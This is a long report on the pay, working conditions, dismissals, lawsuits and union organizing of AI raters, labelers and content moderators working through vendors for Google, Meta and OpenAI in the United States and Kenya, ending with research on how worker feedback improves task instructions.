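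Raters couldn't work more than 29 hours a week, according to KQED, so a raise from $10 to $14 an hour was worth up to $116 a week. In February 2023, about 50 Google workers rallied at the company's headquarters. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported the union's announcement that as many as 5,000 raters had won a raise to as much as $15 an hour. Stackhouse was still earning $14.50 in September, so not everyone got the full $15.

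Public pressure probably helped raters get raises, but it wasn't the only factor. CODE-CWA's *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ* credits the first raise to a meeting between raters and the head of Appen's rating business, and that raise came before the February rally. Appen may also have needed to pay more to attract workers.

The pay campaign had two advantages over a complaint about a guideline. Raters could compare their payslips with the $15 hourly minimum that Google had announced for its contractors in 2019. Appen could also raise pay itself, but it couldn't rewrite Google's instructions about doses.

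Many of them soon lost these gains. In January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all its contracts with the company on March 19. Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimated that this would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada. Vice reported that Google had previously said it had 16,000 raters in total. Appen said it had no advance knowledge of the decision, which followed a "strategic review process," according to NBC Philadelphia.

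No public evidence shows that Google dropped Appen because Appen's raters had organized. The union filed another charge against Google and Appen a week after the announcement, this time over "coercive rules," so that charge can't have provoked the decision. The NLRB docket for that charge, *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024), was still open a year later and listed no finding. But raters at other vendors could see that winning a dispute with their vendor wouldn't protect them if Google stopped using it.

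### Told not to skip

The clearest objection to a guideline came in December 2024, when GlobalLogic announced a change from Google to the rules for rating Gemini, Bard's successor. Until then, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or math. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who receives a specialized question about cardiology. The new instructions, first reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Android Authority, told raters to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and to add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject.

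Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that raters could still skip a task, but only if a significant amount of information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

The new rule requires a rater with no medical knowledge to score the lisinopril pair, which she could have skipped under the old one. She can tell which response is clearer and friendlier but not which dose is safe, and she may well prefer the shorter answer that sounds more certain.

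One contractor questioned the change, saying that skipping had improved accuracy by passing tasks to people who knew more. That is plausible, but a skipped task could also go to someone who knew no more, or to nobody.

Google had reasons to want the ratings anyway. Most people who ask a chatbot about their medicine aren't pharmacists, so it is useful to know whether a lay rater finds the answer understandable. Google also learns less about how Gemini handles difficult prompts if raters skip all of them. The new rule makes sense if Google separates judgments about clarity from judgments about facts, but much less sense if each rater gives one overall score.

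The contractor's objection became public through the press, where Google answered that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. There is no report that Google withdrew the rule, or that anyone punished the contractor for questioning it.

### What "directly" leaves out

Google had said nearly the same thing about Bard in 2023, when it told Alba that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models." In the same reply, it said raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models." Both statements can be true, because a rating can improve a model through intermediate steps without directly changing its output.

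Ratings can affect the chatbot through a reward model, which learns from many ratings and then guides the chatbot's training. Google's reply doesn't establish whether it used these ratings that way. Ratings can also affect the chatbot through evaluation. If Google uses Gemini ratings as it uses search ratings, to compare versions of a product, they can influence which version it releases.

The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose a new version of Gemini gives the better medical answer on 60% of prompts and the old version does on the other 40%. Raters who know medicine recognize the better answer 90% of the time, so they prefer the new version on

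0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of prompts.

Raters who know little medicine might recognize the better answer only 55% of the time. They would then prefer the new version on

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%.

With 400 prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The first group's ratings would show that the new version was better, while the second group's would look like a tie. If the second group picked the more confident answer 65% of the time, and the old version's answer was always the more confident one, the old version would clearly win. Google would then keep the worse chatbot, even though no single rating had changed its algorithms.

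*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that raters at GlobalLogic not only graded AI responses but also rewrote them and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. A reply about "ratings" doesn't cover what happens to a rewritten answer. If a rater who knows no pharmacology rewrites the lisinopril response and Google trains Gemini on the result, her mistake can reach users much more directly than a mistaken rating would.

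### Is the note a feedback channel?

With the notes, Google could ignore the factual scores of anyone who added one, which in the example above would remove the ratings that hid the better version. Google could also count the notes. If raters added one to 40% of cardiology prompts, Google would know that GlobalLogic was sending cardiology to the wrong people.

But such a note describes the rater's knowledge rather than any problem with the guideline. An engineer can use "I don't know this subject" to decide how much weight to give a score. The former nurse who knows that a confidently stated dose is wrong has no reason to write such a note, since she has expertise. She could use the space to object to the rule, but someone would have to read her objection and recognize that it wasn't a disclaimer.

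A rater may also leave the note out if she suspects that she will lose future tasks by admitting ignorance. Google could fix this with little effort by promising that notes won't affect anyone's access to work and by telling raters what changes their notes led to. As reported, the note is a quality label, but it could become a feedback channel if someone at Google replied to it.

### Timers and changing rules

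In 2025 raters again described their work to reporters. Some had five-minute timers, only slightly longer than the three minutes of 2023. Others complained that the rules on hateful content kept changing and that they didn't know how Google used their work. Tangermann's *AI Grunt Work* summarizes accounts in The Guardian of poor conditions and extremely disturbing content. Most of these complaints went to the press, so they don't show whether anyone had told Google first.

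When rules change often, raters need to ask questions. Yet Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic forbade its content moderators to ask one another too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate. A moderator who misunderstood one changed rule and so got 5% of her items wrong would miss that target even if she got everything else right, though a colleague could have corrected her in a minute. GlobalLogic may have feared that moderators would pass on wrong answers, but the restriction also makes it harder for them to discover that the same rule is confusing several of them.

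Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, helped train Google's AI to screen out hate and violence, and some of the material showed child sexual abuse. She once got a waiver form warning that the work could harm her mental health. She didn't sign it, and GlobalLogic apparently didn't press her. Fraizer reports no punishment for not signing, and the working conditions didn't change.

### The "social spaces" policy

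The most bitter dispute at GlobalLogic began over pay. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, and "super raters," who usually had advanced degrees, earned $20 or more. People hired through staffing firms earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school worker, was one of the first 25 super raters and became a task lead.

On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send their 1,800 coworkers a survey about pay and conditions. About two weeks later, GlobalLogic announced a new policy on "social spaces." Levario told Bloomberg that managers also deleted posts about working conditions and held a meeting to discourage further posts. Eidelson (2025) reports Levario's account and the union's complaint in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*.

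Fraizer describes the policy as a ban on using the social channels during working hours, while the union's complaint describes a ban on discussing wages there, with other non-work topics still allowed. The difference matters legally because an employer can sometimes restrict all chat at work, but if it allows other non-work topics, it generally has to let employees talk about pay.

A recording obtained by Bloomberg and The Nation supports the union's version, so this part of the case doesn't depend on Levario's word. In it, a manager encourages staff to share jokes and memes but calls talk about money, days off and benefits "more of a one-on-one thing." GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation.

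The day after the meeting, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint about GlobalLogic managers with its parent company, Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 the next Monday morning. By 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. He said GlobalLogic told him it was for violating the new policy.

The four-hour gap between the reply and Levario's dismissal looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that his complaint to Hitachi caused the dismissal. GlobalLogic might already have decided to fire him over his posts, though that would hardly be a better defense, since the union says the posts were legally protected. His complaint to the parent company came back to the subsidiary, so it gave him little of the independence that a whistleblowing channel is supposed to provide.

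When managers told the team of another super rater, Michael Bailey, that its workload would increase, he said it would be nice to have their laid-off colleagues back to help. A leader replied that nobody was restricting his right to discuss conditions but that there was "a time and place." GlobalLogic later called him to a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded with consent, and told him that his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect. He shared the recording in a private chat for union members. GlobalLogic fired Bailey after a leader got into the chat and saw the recording. It also fired a third worker after she warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

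Some workers kept speaking out despite the firings, and union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal. In April, workers sent GlobalLogic a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security.

Levario's survey was about pay and conditions, Bailey's remark was about staffing, and the third worker's warning was about union membership. None of them had objected to a guideline. Their cases are good evidence that speaking up about pay and conditions at GlobalLogic was risky, but weaker evidence that it was risky to tell a lead the lisinopril rule was wrong, since a manager who fears a union may not mind a question about doses. Still, a rater who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may not want to risk questioning a guideline. Ending serious talk in the channels also removed a place where raters could have discussed guidelines with each other.

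### What the labor board did

The union filed three charges over GlobalLogic in 2025, which brought its total to five, including two earlier charges against Google and Appen. The NLRB dockets for the first and third GlobalLogic charges are both titled *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025). The docket for the second, *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025), also names Digitive, one of the staffing firms.

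| Filed | Companies charged | Alleged | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2023 | Google, Appen | Unlawful dismissal; coercive statements | Open, April 2025 |
| January 29, 2024 | Google, Appen | Coercive rules | Open, February 2025 |
| February 18, 2025 | GlobalLogic, Hitachi | Retaliation; coercive rules | Open, December 2025 |
| March 7, 2025 | GlobalLogic, Digitive, Hitachi | Retaliation; coercive actions such as surveillance | Open, November 2025 |
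| May 30, 2025 | GlobalLogic, Hitachi | Unlawful dismissal | Open, April 2026 |

None of the dockets lists a finding for either side, and the phrase "joint employers" in their titles reflects only whom the union accused. All five charges concern dismissals, rules about speech or pressure on workers, not whether a guideline was wrong. The board can order a company to change an unlawful policy or reinstate a worker with back pay, but it has no power over how Google scores medical answers.

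President Trump's firing of the board member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 may explain some of the delay, because it left the board without the quorum it needs to decide cases. But it doesn't fully explain why the charges over Appen, the first of them from 2023, showed no progress. Board members get involved only after agency staff have investigated a charge, found merit in it and brought the case before a judge.

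The board has since regained its quorum. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (December 2026) warns that the board's Republican majority may reconsider several precedents, so waiting may not have helped the raters.

### More than 200 layoffs

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in early 2025, and about 1,400 remained by May. A larger dispute over job losses followed. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products, at GlobalLogic and other firms, lost their jobs without warning in August. AFP reports almost 250 job losses and dates them to September.

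Workers alleged that the layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Some raters feared they had trained the AI systems that replaced them, according to Goreja's summary of WIRED's reporting in the Business Standard. Other possible explanations are that Google needed fewer ratings that summer or wanted to spend less.

The number of layoffs can't show whether they were retaliatory, because even random cuts would have removed some union supporters. A much higher layoff rate among signers of the April letter would support the allegation, but no such figures are public. The evidence for retaliation is therefore much stronger for Levario and Bailey, whose dismissals followed specific warnings or complaints, than for the 200.

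### Who employs the raters?

Google has consistently said that its suppliers are responsible for the raters' employment. In 2023 it said that suppliers determined pay, benefits, hours, "tasks assigned" and employment changes. In 2025 it told Bloomberg that GlobalLogic's raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet." It added that it chooses suppliers carefully, expects them to treat workers fairly and audits them against its code of conduct.

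The union argues that Google controls the work, regardless of who pays the workers. Emma Shibley, a technical writer for Accenture and Google, said in a release from the Alphabet Workers Union that there was a "direct line of control" from Google to working conditions. The change to the skip rule shows that Google controlled the content of the task, because Google decided on the change and GlobalLogic announced it. It doesn't show that Google also set GlobalLogic's pay rates or chose to fire Levario, and the charges over GlobalLogic name Hitachi, not Google.

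Both sides could be right about different parts of the job. But under Google's answer, every complaint goes to the vendor, even one about a rule that only Google can change. Google's audits might catch a vendor that mistreats its workers, but checking compliance with a code of conduct doesn't show whether raters think the guidelines make sense.

The law remains unsettled on whether Google is a joint employer of its contractors. In January 2025 the labor board ruled that Google was a joint employer of another group of contractors, but a court nullified that decision in April. On April 8, 2026, the board ruled that Google and Accenture Flex had to bargain as joint employers with a unit of writers and design analysts. Their jobs had included improving answers from Google's search engine and chatbot, according to Fortune (2023).

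The 2026 ruling on Google's refusal to bargain (NLRB, 2026) did not settle the dispute. Google had refused in order to contest the union's certification, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that it can now take its argument to court. The ruling covers Accenture's workers, not GlobalLogic's raters.

If courts did treat Google as the raters' joint employer, the company would have to negotiate with any union they elected. The law would require it to discuss pay and hours, and probably time limits, but not necessarily what counts as a good medical answer. Someone could still raise the lisinopril rule directly with Google during those negotiations.

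## African content moderators and labelers

Meta, like Google, says it doesn't employ the people its vendors hire. In Kenya, nearly 200 people who moderated Facebook content for the vendor Sama have taken Meta to court. Sama has also supplied labelers to OpenAI and to Meta's own AI projects, so the moderators' disputes help show how a major labeling vendor treats workers who complain.

### Daniel Motaung at Sama

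Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. In 2019 he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union, and Sama fired him. TIME published his story in February 2022, along with other Sama workers' accounts of widespread trauma and pay as low as $1.50 an hour. That May he sued Meta and Sama, alleging forced labor, human trafficking and union busting.

Part of Motaung's case is that the job adverts gave no warning that he would be reviewing beheadings and child abuse. In *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Njenga Kimani, a Nairobi researcher, who said some recruits from other African countries had expected to work as telephone assistants.

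Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Meta didn't comment directly on the lawsuit but has said it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously. A month after Motaung sued, lawyers for the two companies asked the court for a gag order, arguing that his interviews could prejudice the case. The order would have kept him from talking to the press even if his contract allowed it. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him.

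A joint complaint carries more weight, but a campaign has visible leaders, and a vendor can weaken it by removing one of them. A court has not yet decided whether Sama did that to Motaung. *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Kenya's labor court refused Sama's request to dismiss his amended petition and told both Sama and Meta to answer it.

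### Filtering toxic text for OpenAI

In late 2021, Sama's workers began reading and labeling passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. TIME reported in January 2023 that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, told Hendrix that Sama had promised counseling before the work began. By the second week, he could see that people on his team were detached and disturbed. He went to the counseling department and then to management. When neither helped, he knocked on a director's door and warned that the team would take matters into its own hands. He said that the directors thought this was arrogant and that Sama later terminated his contract.

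Mathenge knows whom he told and what they did, but he can only infer why he lost his job. The end of the project doesn't seem to be the reason, because he says his team carried on with other work. The directors may have objected to his ultimatum more than to his request for counseling. Hendrix's interview includes no reply from Sama. Sama had told TIME that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. OpenAI said that pay and mental health care were Sama's responsibility.

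Mathenge complained about the care his team received, not about how OpenAI wanted the text labeled. He also doubted that workers could have challenged a rule. He said that Sama and Majorel, another outsourcing firm in Nairobi, hired vulnerable young people who needed the paycheck and would find it "quite hard" to raise a hand and say "I don't believe in this policy."

One objection at Sama did change what a client received. Mathenge confirmed to Hendrix that the OpenAI work had also involved collecting sexual and violent images, some of which were illegal under American law, according to TIME. Sama told TIME that its East African team had raised concerns with executives, who stopped the image project and canceled the rest of the OpenAI work. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect illegal images and blamed a miscommunication.

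Sama's executives had their own reason to act on that objection, because illegal images put the company in legal danger. They made the decision in February 2022, the month TIME published Motaung's story, and may also have wanted to avoid a second scandal. A vendor would have less reason to act on a complaint about a rule that rewards overconfident lisinopril doses, because such a rule puts it at much less risk.

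### A mass dismissal and a union

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. More than 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the cuts particularly affected moderators working in languages such as Hausa and Zulu. Forty-three of them sued in March. The group has since grown to about 185, and the Centre reports that they want $1.6 billion in compensation.

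The moderators say they lost their jobs for trying to organize a union and that Majorel, which took over the Facebook work, then blacklisted them, MyJoyOnline reports. Their suit also alleges that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama said it regretted taking on content moderation and was leaving that work to concentrate on data annotation.

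Sama closed the whole operation, so the redundancies alone can't show that it singled out organizers, though it might have closed the operation partly because of the organizers. The alleged instruction to Majorel should be easier to prove, since an order not to hire 200 people would probably have left emails. Majorel's hiring records could also show whether it turned away experienced Hausa speakers and hired beginners.

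On May 1, more than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. The vote came after the redundancies, so it can't have caused them. Mathenge helped run the union. Other organizers included Sonia Kgomo, a Facebook moderator and petitioner in the lawsuit, and James Oyange, who had moderated TikTok for Majorel. They wanted better pay, proper psychological care and honest contracts. Oyange's own contract described him as a customer service representative, and he said nobody would explain why.

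The union and the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.io mapped how work and data flow from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The maps are among the union's most useful results for anyone trying to report a problem, because a worker who knows only her project's code name could use them to narrow down which company wrote her instructions.

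Collective bargaining has been harder to achieve. According to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, a Kenyan court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from workplace agreements. The ruling could help current labelers more than the former moderators, who no longer have a workplace to bargain over.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

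On June 2, 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta, not Sama, was the moderators' "true employer," according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, presented the decision as more final than it was. The judge was ruling on an application made while the main case was pending, and another court later reviewed the ruling, according to Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023).

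The court had also ordered the companies to keep paying the moderators during the case. Kgomo told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had gone eight months without pay and that many of their work permits had expired, so they could not work legally or afford a flight home. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reported that another judge found a few days later that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed the order.

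Kimani put a moderator's pay at $429 a month, so losing eight months' pay would cost her $3,432, almost exactly what the American rater in the earlier calculation stood to lose in eight weeks. A 2% risk of that loss has an expected cost of about $69 for either worker. This is 16% of a week's pay for the American but 16% of a month's pay for the Kenyan moderator, so complaining is about four times as expensive for the moderator relative to her earnings.

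Workers can also have trouble finding another job. Oyange said employers who searched for his name would see him as a troublemaker. Kiana Monique Arendse, one of the lead petitioners, said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Meta argued for years that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a company based elsewhere. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024. Meta and Sama continued to contest it, but in July 2025 the labor court refused to suspend the case, as Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed* reported. The court postponed a ruling in February 2026. On April 22 it ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination, along with several witnesses who had given statements for Sama and for Kenya's occupational safety authorities.

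O'Hanlon had stated that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators say these statements are misleading. Her evidence could show how closely Meta supervised the work, and therefore whether it could have heard from moderators directly.

Capital Business reported in April that the court had not yet set a hearing date. By August, another 30 former moderators had sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them, identified only as MAE, accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing those who did not comply. In November, Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability. The main claims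 remain undecided four and a half years after Motaung sued.

The Kenyan government may make such cases harder to bring. In 2025, tech workers challenged a business bill that the Senate had passed. They claimed that it was a response to the suit against Meta and followed heavy lobbying by the industry (Nderi, 2025, *Kenya*). The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group led by the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, says the bill would give tech companies immunity for rights violations.

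### Remotasks and the Data Labelers Association

Moderators at Sama worked in one office and could meet, but labelers on Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, mostly worked alone. Remotasks withdrew from Kenya in March 2024. The Oversight Lab says the platform disabled accounts without notice and left many people without wages they had earned. Hapa Kenya (2026) reports the accusation but includes no reply from Scale.

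There is no sign that complaints led to the withdrawal. Scale may have found workers elsewhere or had trouble with fraud. But a labeler who had noticed a fault in her instructions lost the account she could have used to report it, and the people who could have confirmed the fault lost their accounts too.

Kenyan labelers formed the Data Labelers Association in 2025. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (2026) that she would have good pay and protection from harm if she worked directly for Meta. Those are her reasons for favoring direct employment, which would also leave fewer companies between labelers and the people who write their instructions. Kings Korodi, who co-founded another Nairobi group, Techworker Community Africa, objects to the accuracy scores and automated task allocation that help decide whether labelers keep their jobs. He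 was talking about income and job security, but his complaint is closer to the problem of test questions.

These groups have given labelers public representatives. Arends mentions no agreement between them and a vendor or lab.

### What the smart-glasses workers disclosed

On February 27, 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published accounts from some of Sama's labelers, who were concerned about Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. They were labeling video from the glasses so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret what a wearer sees.

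Kenyan workers labeling footage from Meta's AI glasses said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate moments* describes a recording made after the wearer left the glasses on a bedside table. His wife came in and undressed, apparently unaware of the camera. The footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026). One worker doubted that these users understood what they were sharing: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

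Meta needed to know that the wearer's wife was in the video, because his consent doesn't cover her and Meta's record of who opted in wouldn't reveal that she was there. The labeler could see the problem at once. But The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that labelers had no way to flag footage they believed someone had recorded without consent, and couldn't refuse the work without risking their jobs. They went to the press even though Sama's confidentiality agreements restrict what workers can disclose. It is unclear whether any of them tried telling a team lead first.

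A labeler whom Arends calls Grace said that around midnight on the day the story came out, Meta cleared all the queues and no more work arrived.

Grace also said managers started looking for whoever had leaked the information and warned staff, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you." In early March, Britain's privacy regulator asked Meta how it handled the footage. On March 31 the Kenyan regulator confirmed that it was also investigating, and American consumers brought a class action over Meta's privacy claims. On April 16, Sama announced that Meta had ended a major contract and that 1,108 employees would lose their jobs. They reportedly had six days to leave.

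### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta told reporters that Sama "don't meet our standards" but wouldn't say which ones. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure, and allAfrica reports that Sama tried to persuade Meta to keep the work going. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement and a petitioner in the moderators' case, said Meta was enforcing "standards of secrecy" and retaliating against the people who had spoken out. Meta had not responded to that allegation when The Next Web published its article.

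The cleared queues and the timing suggest that the story contributed to the end of the contract. Grace also said managers told staff that the story was the reason. The managers were in a position to know, since Sama had been negotiating with Meta, but they also had a motive to blame the leakers instead of their own performance.

Even if Sama lost the contract because of the story, Meta may not have meant to punish anyone. A company facing public anger over strangers' bedrooms in its training data has good reason to stop the labeling immediately, and may want to drop the vendor once regulators start asking questions. The known dates are consistent with both retaliation and damage control.

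Other causes are possible. Hapa Kenya mentions speculation that Meta was retreating from the Kenyan investigation. The moderators' lawsuits also gave Meta a reason to leave the country, but they had been going on for years and don't explain why it acted that spring. According to Tech-ish, neither company has said whether the glasses project was the work that ended. Meta's official explanation would be much easier to believe if it could produce a critical review of Sama from before February.

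The disclosure therefore probably helped to end the contract, but deliberate retaliation is unproven. Labelers elsewhere may not care much whether it was retaliation, since only a few of the 1,108 can have talked to the newspapers and the rest lost their jobs as well. Grace, who had been at Sama for over a decade, earned 30,000 shillings a month, or about $230. At that rate, the whole group would lose roughly $255,000 in one month without work. The earlier calculation counted only a rater's own lost income, but a labeler at Sama would now also have to consider a thousand colleagues, some of whom might urge her to keep quiet.

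### Links between countries

African workers have also looked for allies abroad. In Nairobi in April 2025, UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. Its member unions, from several continents, want secure jobs and protection from psychological harm. The alliance could make it harder for a client to escape a dispute by moving the work to another country.

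Data Workers United is open to labelers as well as moderators. It held its first online meeting in late November 2026, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that more than 100 people attended. Its founders include data workers from Kenya, Argentina, Brazil, Germany and the United States, along with the Distributed AI Research Institute and Superrr, a Berlin nonprofit. A philanthropic organization in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, funds it. Over the next two years, the group plans to offer training and help with labor disputes, and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

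At the meeting, someone asked how to organize where no community of workers exists yet. NDAs make organizing harder. A Venezuelan colleague advised breaking the isolation by talking to others and gathering information. Data Workers United is weeks old and has no results yet.

### What the workers asked for

| Subject | What workers wanted | What they had obtained by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Higher wages; pay owed after dismissal | An order to continue moderators' salaries, which Kgomo said brought no money |
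| Health | Care from people qualified to treat trauma | A 2023 order for psychological care, in a ruling that another court later reviewed |
| Contracts | Honest job descriptions, proper notice and direct employment | Confirmation that Kenyan courts can hear the case against Meta |
| Right to speak | Freedom to organize without dismissal or blacklisting | A 2026 ruling that outsourced workers may join unions |
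| Guidelines and outputs | An end to labeling footage of people who don't know about it | Investigations in Britain and Kenya |

The wording in the last row is inferred from the labelers' accounts, since no organization seems to have campaigned on that point. Very little of the organizing is about the quality of models. The organizers interviewed by Hendrix, Arends and Dachwitz talk about pay, trauma, recognition and security, and none of them asks for a say over labeling rules. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT who want the companies to face up to the human toll of the work.

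The workers may still have had doubts about their instructions, but someone who watches killings for eight hours a day has more urgent complaints. According to The Next Web, 81% of 144 former Sama moderators who underwent clinical assessment had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They weren't a random sample, but even half that figure would be alarming. Lawsuits also leave out complaints about quality, because a court can compensate someone for unlawful dismissal but not for having to follow a foolish rule.

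Some of these demands could still improve the data. A labeler with a permanent job has less to fear from questioning a rule, and one who isn't traumatized can probably judge more carefully. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). If regulators act, they could also require vendors, at little extra cost, to set up a way to report faulty instructions.

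### When local knowledge doesn't count

Rules about language are one area where workers may know things that clients don't. Meta treats the Kikuyu word *tugeges* as a slur meaning "retarded Kikuyu." The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) calls this an extreme misinterpretation and notes that Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission sees the word more as a political term for blind followers.

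Meta has reason to be careful, because Kenya suffered ethnic violence after its 2007 election and a political insult can also be an ethnic one. But if the commission is right, Meta's rule removes ordinary political argument. A Kikuyu-speaking moderator might know that and still have to apply the definition. In AI labeling, raters who followed the same definition could teach a chatbot to refuse harmless questions about Kenyan politics, and the rule would look sound because the raters mostly agreed with each other.

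The objection to *tugeges* came from a law journal's submission to the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The journal's staff could object without a worker ID and without risking their jobs. Moderators apply the rule far more often, but there is no public record of what they thought of it.

Companies don't always listen to outsiders with local knowledge either. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, local groups known as "trusted partners" could report dangerous posts to Meta. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that Ethiopian partners accused the company of complacency, and that Facebook staff told one partner they were not "arbiters of truth." She also writes that Facebook had preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts because removal could hurt its engagement figures.

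In 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. His son is suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred. Meta has said it invests heavily in moderation and works with people who have local expertise, and it argued that the case belonged in an American court. The High Court has agreed to hear the case but not yet decided whether Meta was at fault.

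Gathimba is a critic of Meta, and the partners' complaints give only their side. If the complaints are accurate, removing the risk to the person reporting doesn't ensure that the company acts. The partners didn't work for a vendor that could dismiss them, and they could contact the company directly, but they still couldn't get Facebook to take down posts they considered dangerous.

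## What happens when raters can answer back

Meta's partners in Ethiopia could contact the company directly but got little response. Researchers have tested what happens when a client does respond. In most of their experiments, Mechanical Turk workers pointed out unclear instructions in a small task, and the client then replied or rewrote the task.

### Comments before the work starts

In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017) recruited seven experienced clients, who each designed three tasks: sorting websites by their stance on legalizing marijuana, copying the answer to a search query from a web page, and summarizing a video. Three to seven workers tried a small sample of each task and commented on it, and the client then revised the design. The researchers randomly assigned workers to the original or the revised version. The clients compared the results without knowing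 which version they came from, and preferred those from the revised task 51 times and those from the original 31 times.

Some comments exposed gaps in the instructions. One worker had to skip a question about nutrition because the linked page didn't answer it, and wanted the instructions to cover such cases. Forty-nine percent of the comments were about the interface, such as reports of broken links.

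The workers' comments may not explain all of the improvement. The clients also saw the sample results and got a second try at writing the task, which might have helped even without the comments. And they judged which results they liked better, which is a looser measure than accuracy.

*In Search of Ambiguity* did measure accuracy. Its procedure for the question "Is there a dog in this image?" works as follows:

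1. The client posts the question with one unclear example, such as a toy dog. Workers search the web for other pictures that the question doesn't settle, and give each a short tag.
2. The client clicks on the useful pictures to mark them "yes" or "no" and ignores the rest.
3. Software adds the marked pictures, their tags or both to the instructions, and other workers label the real images.
4. The client checks a sample of the labels. If they are poor, the search starts again.

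One worker submitted an image of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog," and the researchers learned from it that the term also means a small breed. Another sent a photo of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognized him as the reality-show star Dog the Bounty Hunter. An automatic filter for careless workers might well have removed the second worker.

The researchers tried five versions of the instructions on six tasks about dogs, with nine workers for each version of each task. The averages below weight the six tasks equally. In the hardest task, workers had to find "fake dogs," by which the client meant animals that people mistake for dogs.

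| Added to the instructions | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 47.8% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Unclear pictures, marked by the client | 85.8% | 68.5% |
| Tags for those pictures | 89.3% | 79.0% |
| Pictures and tags | 88.6% | 81.8% |

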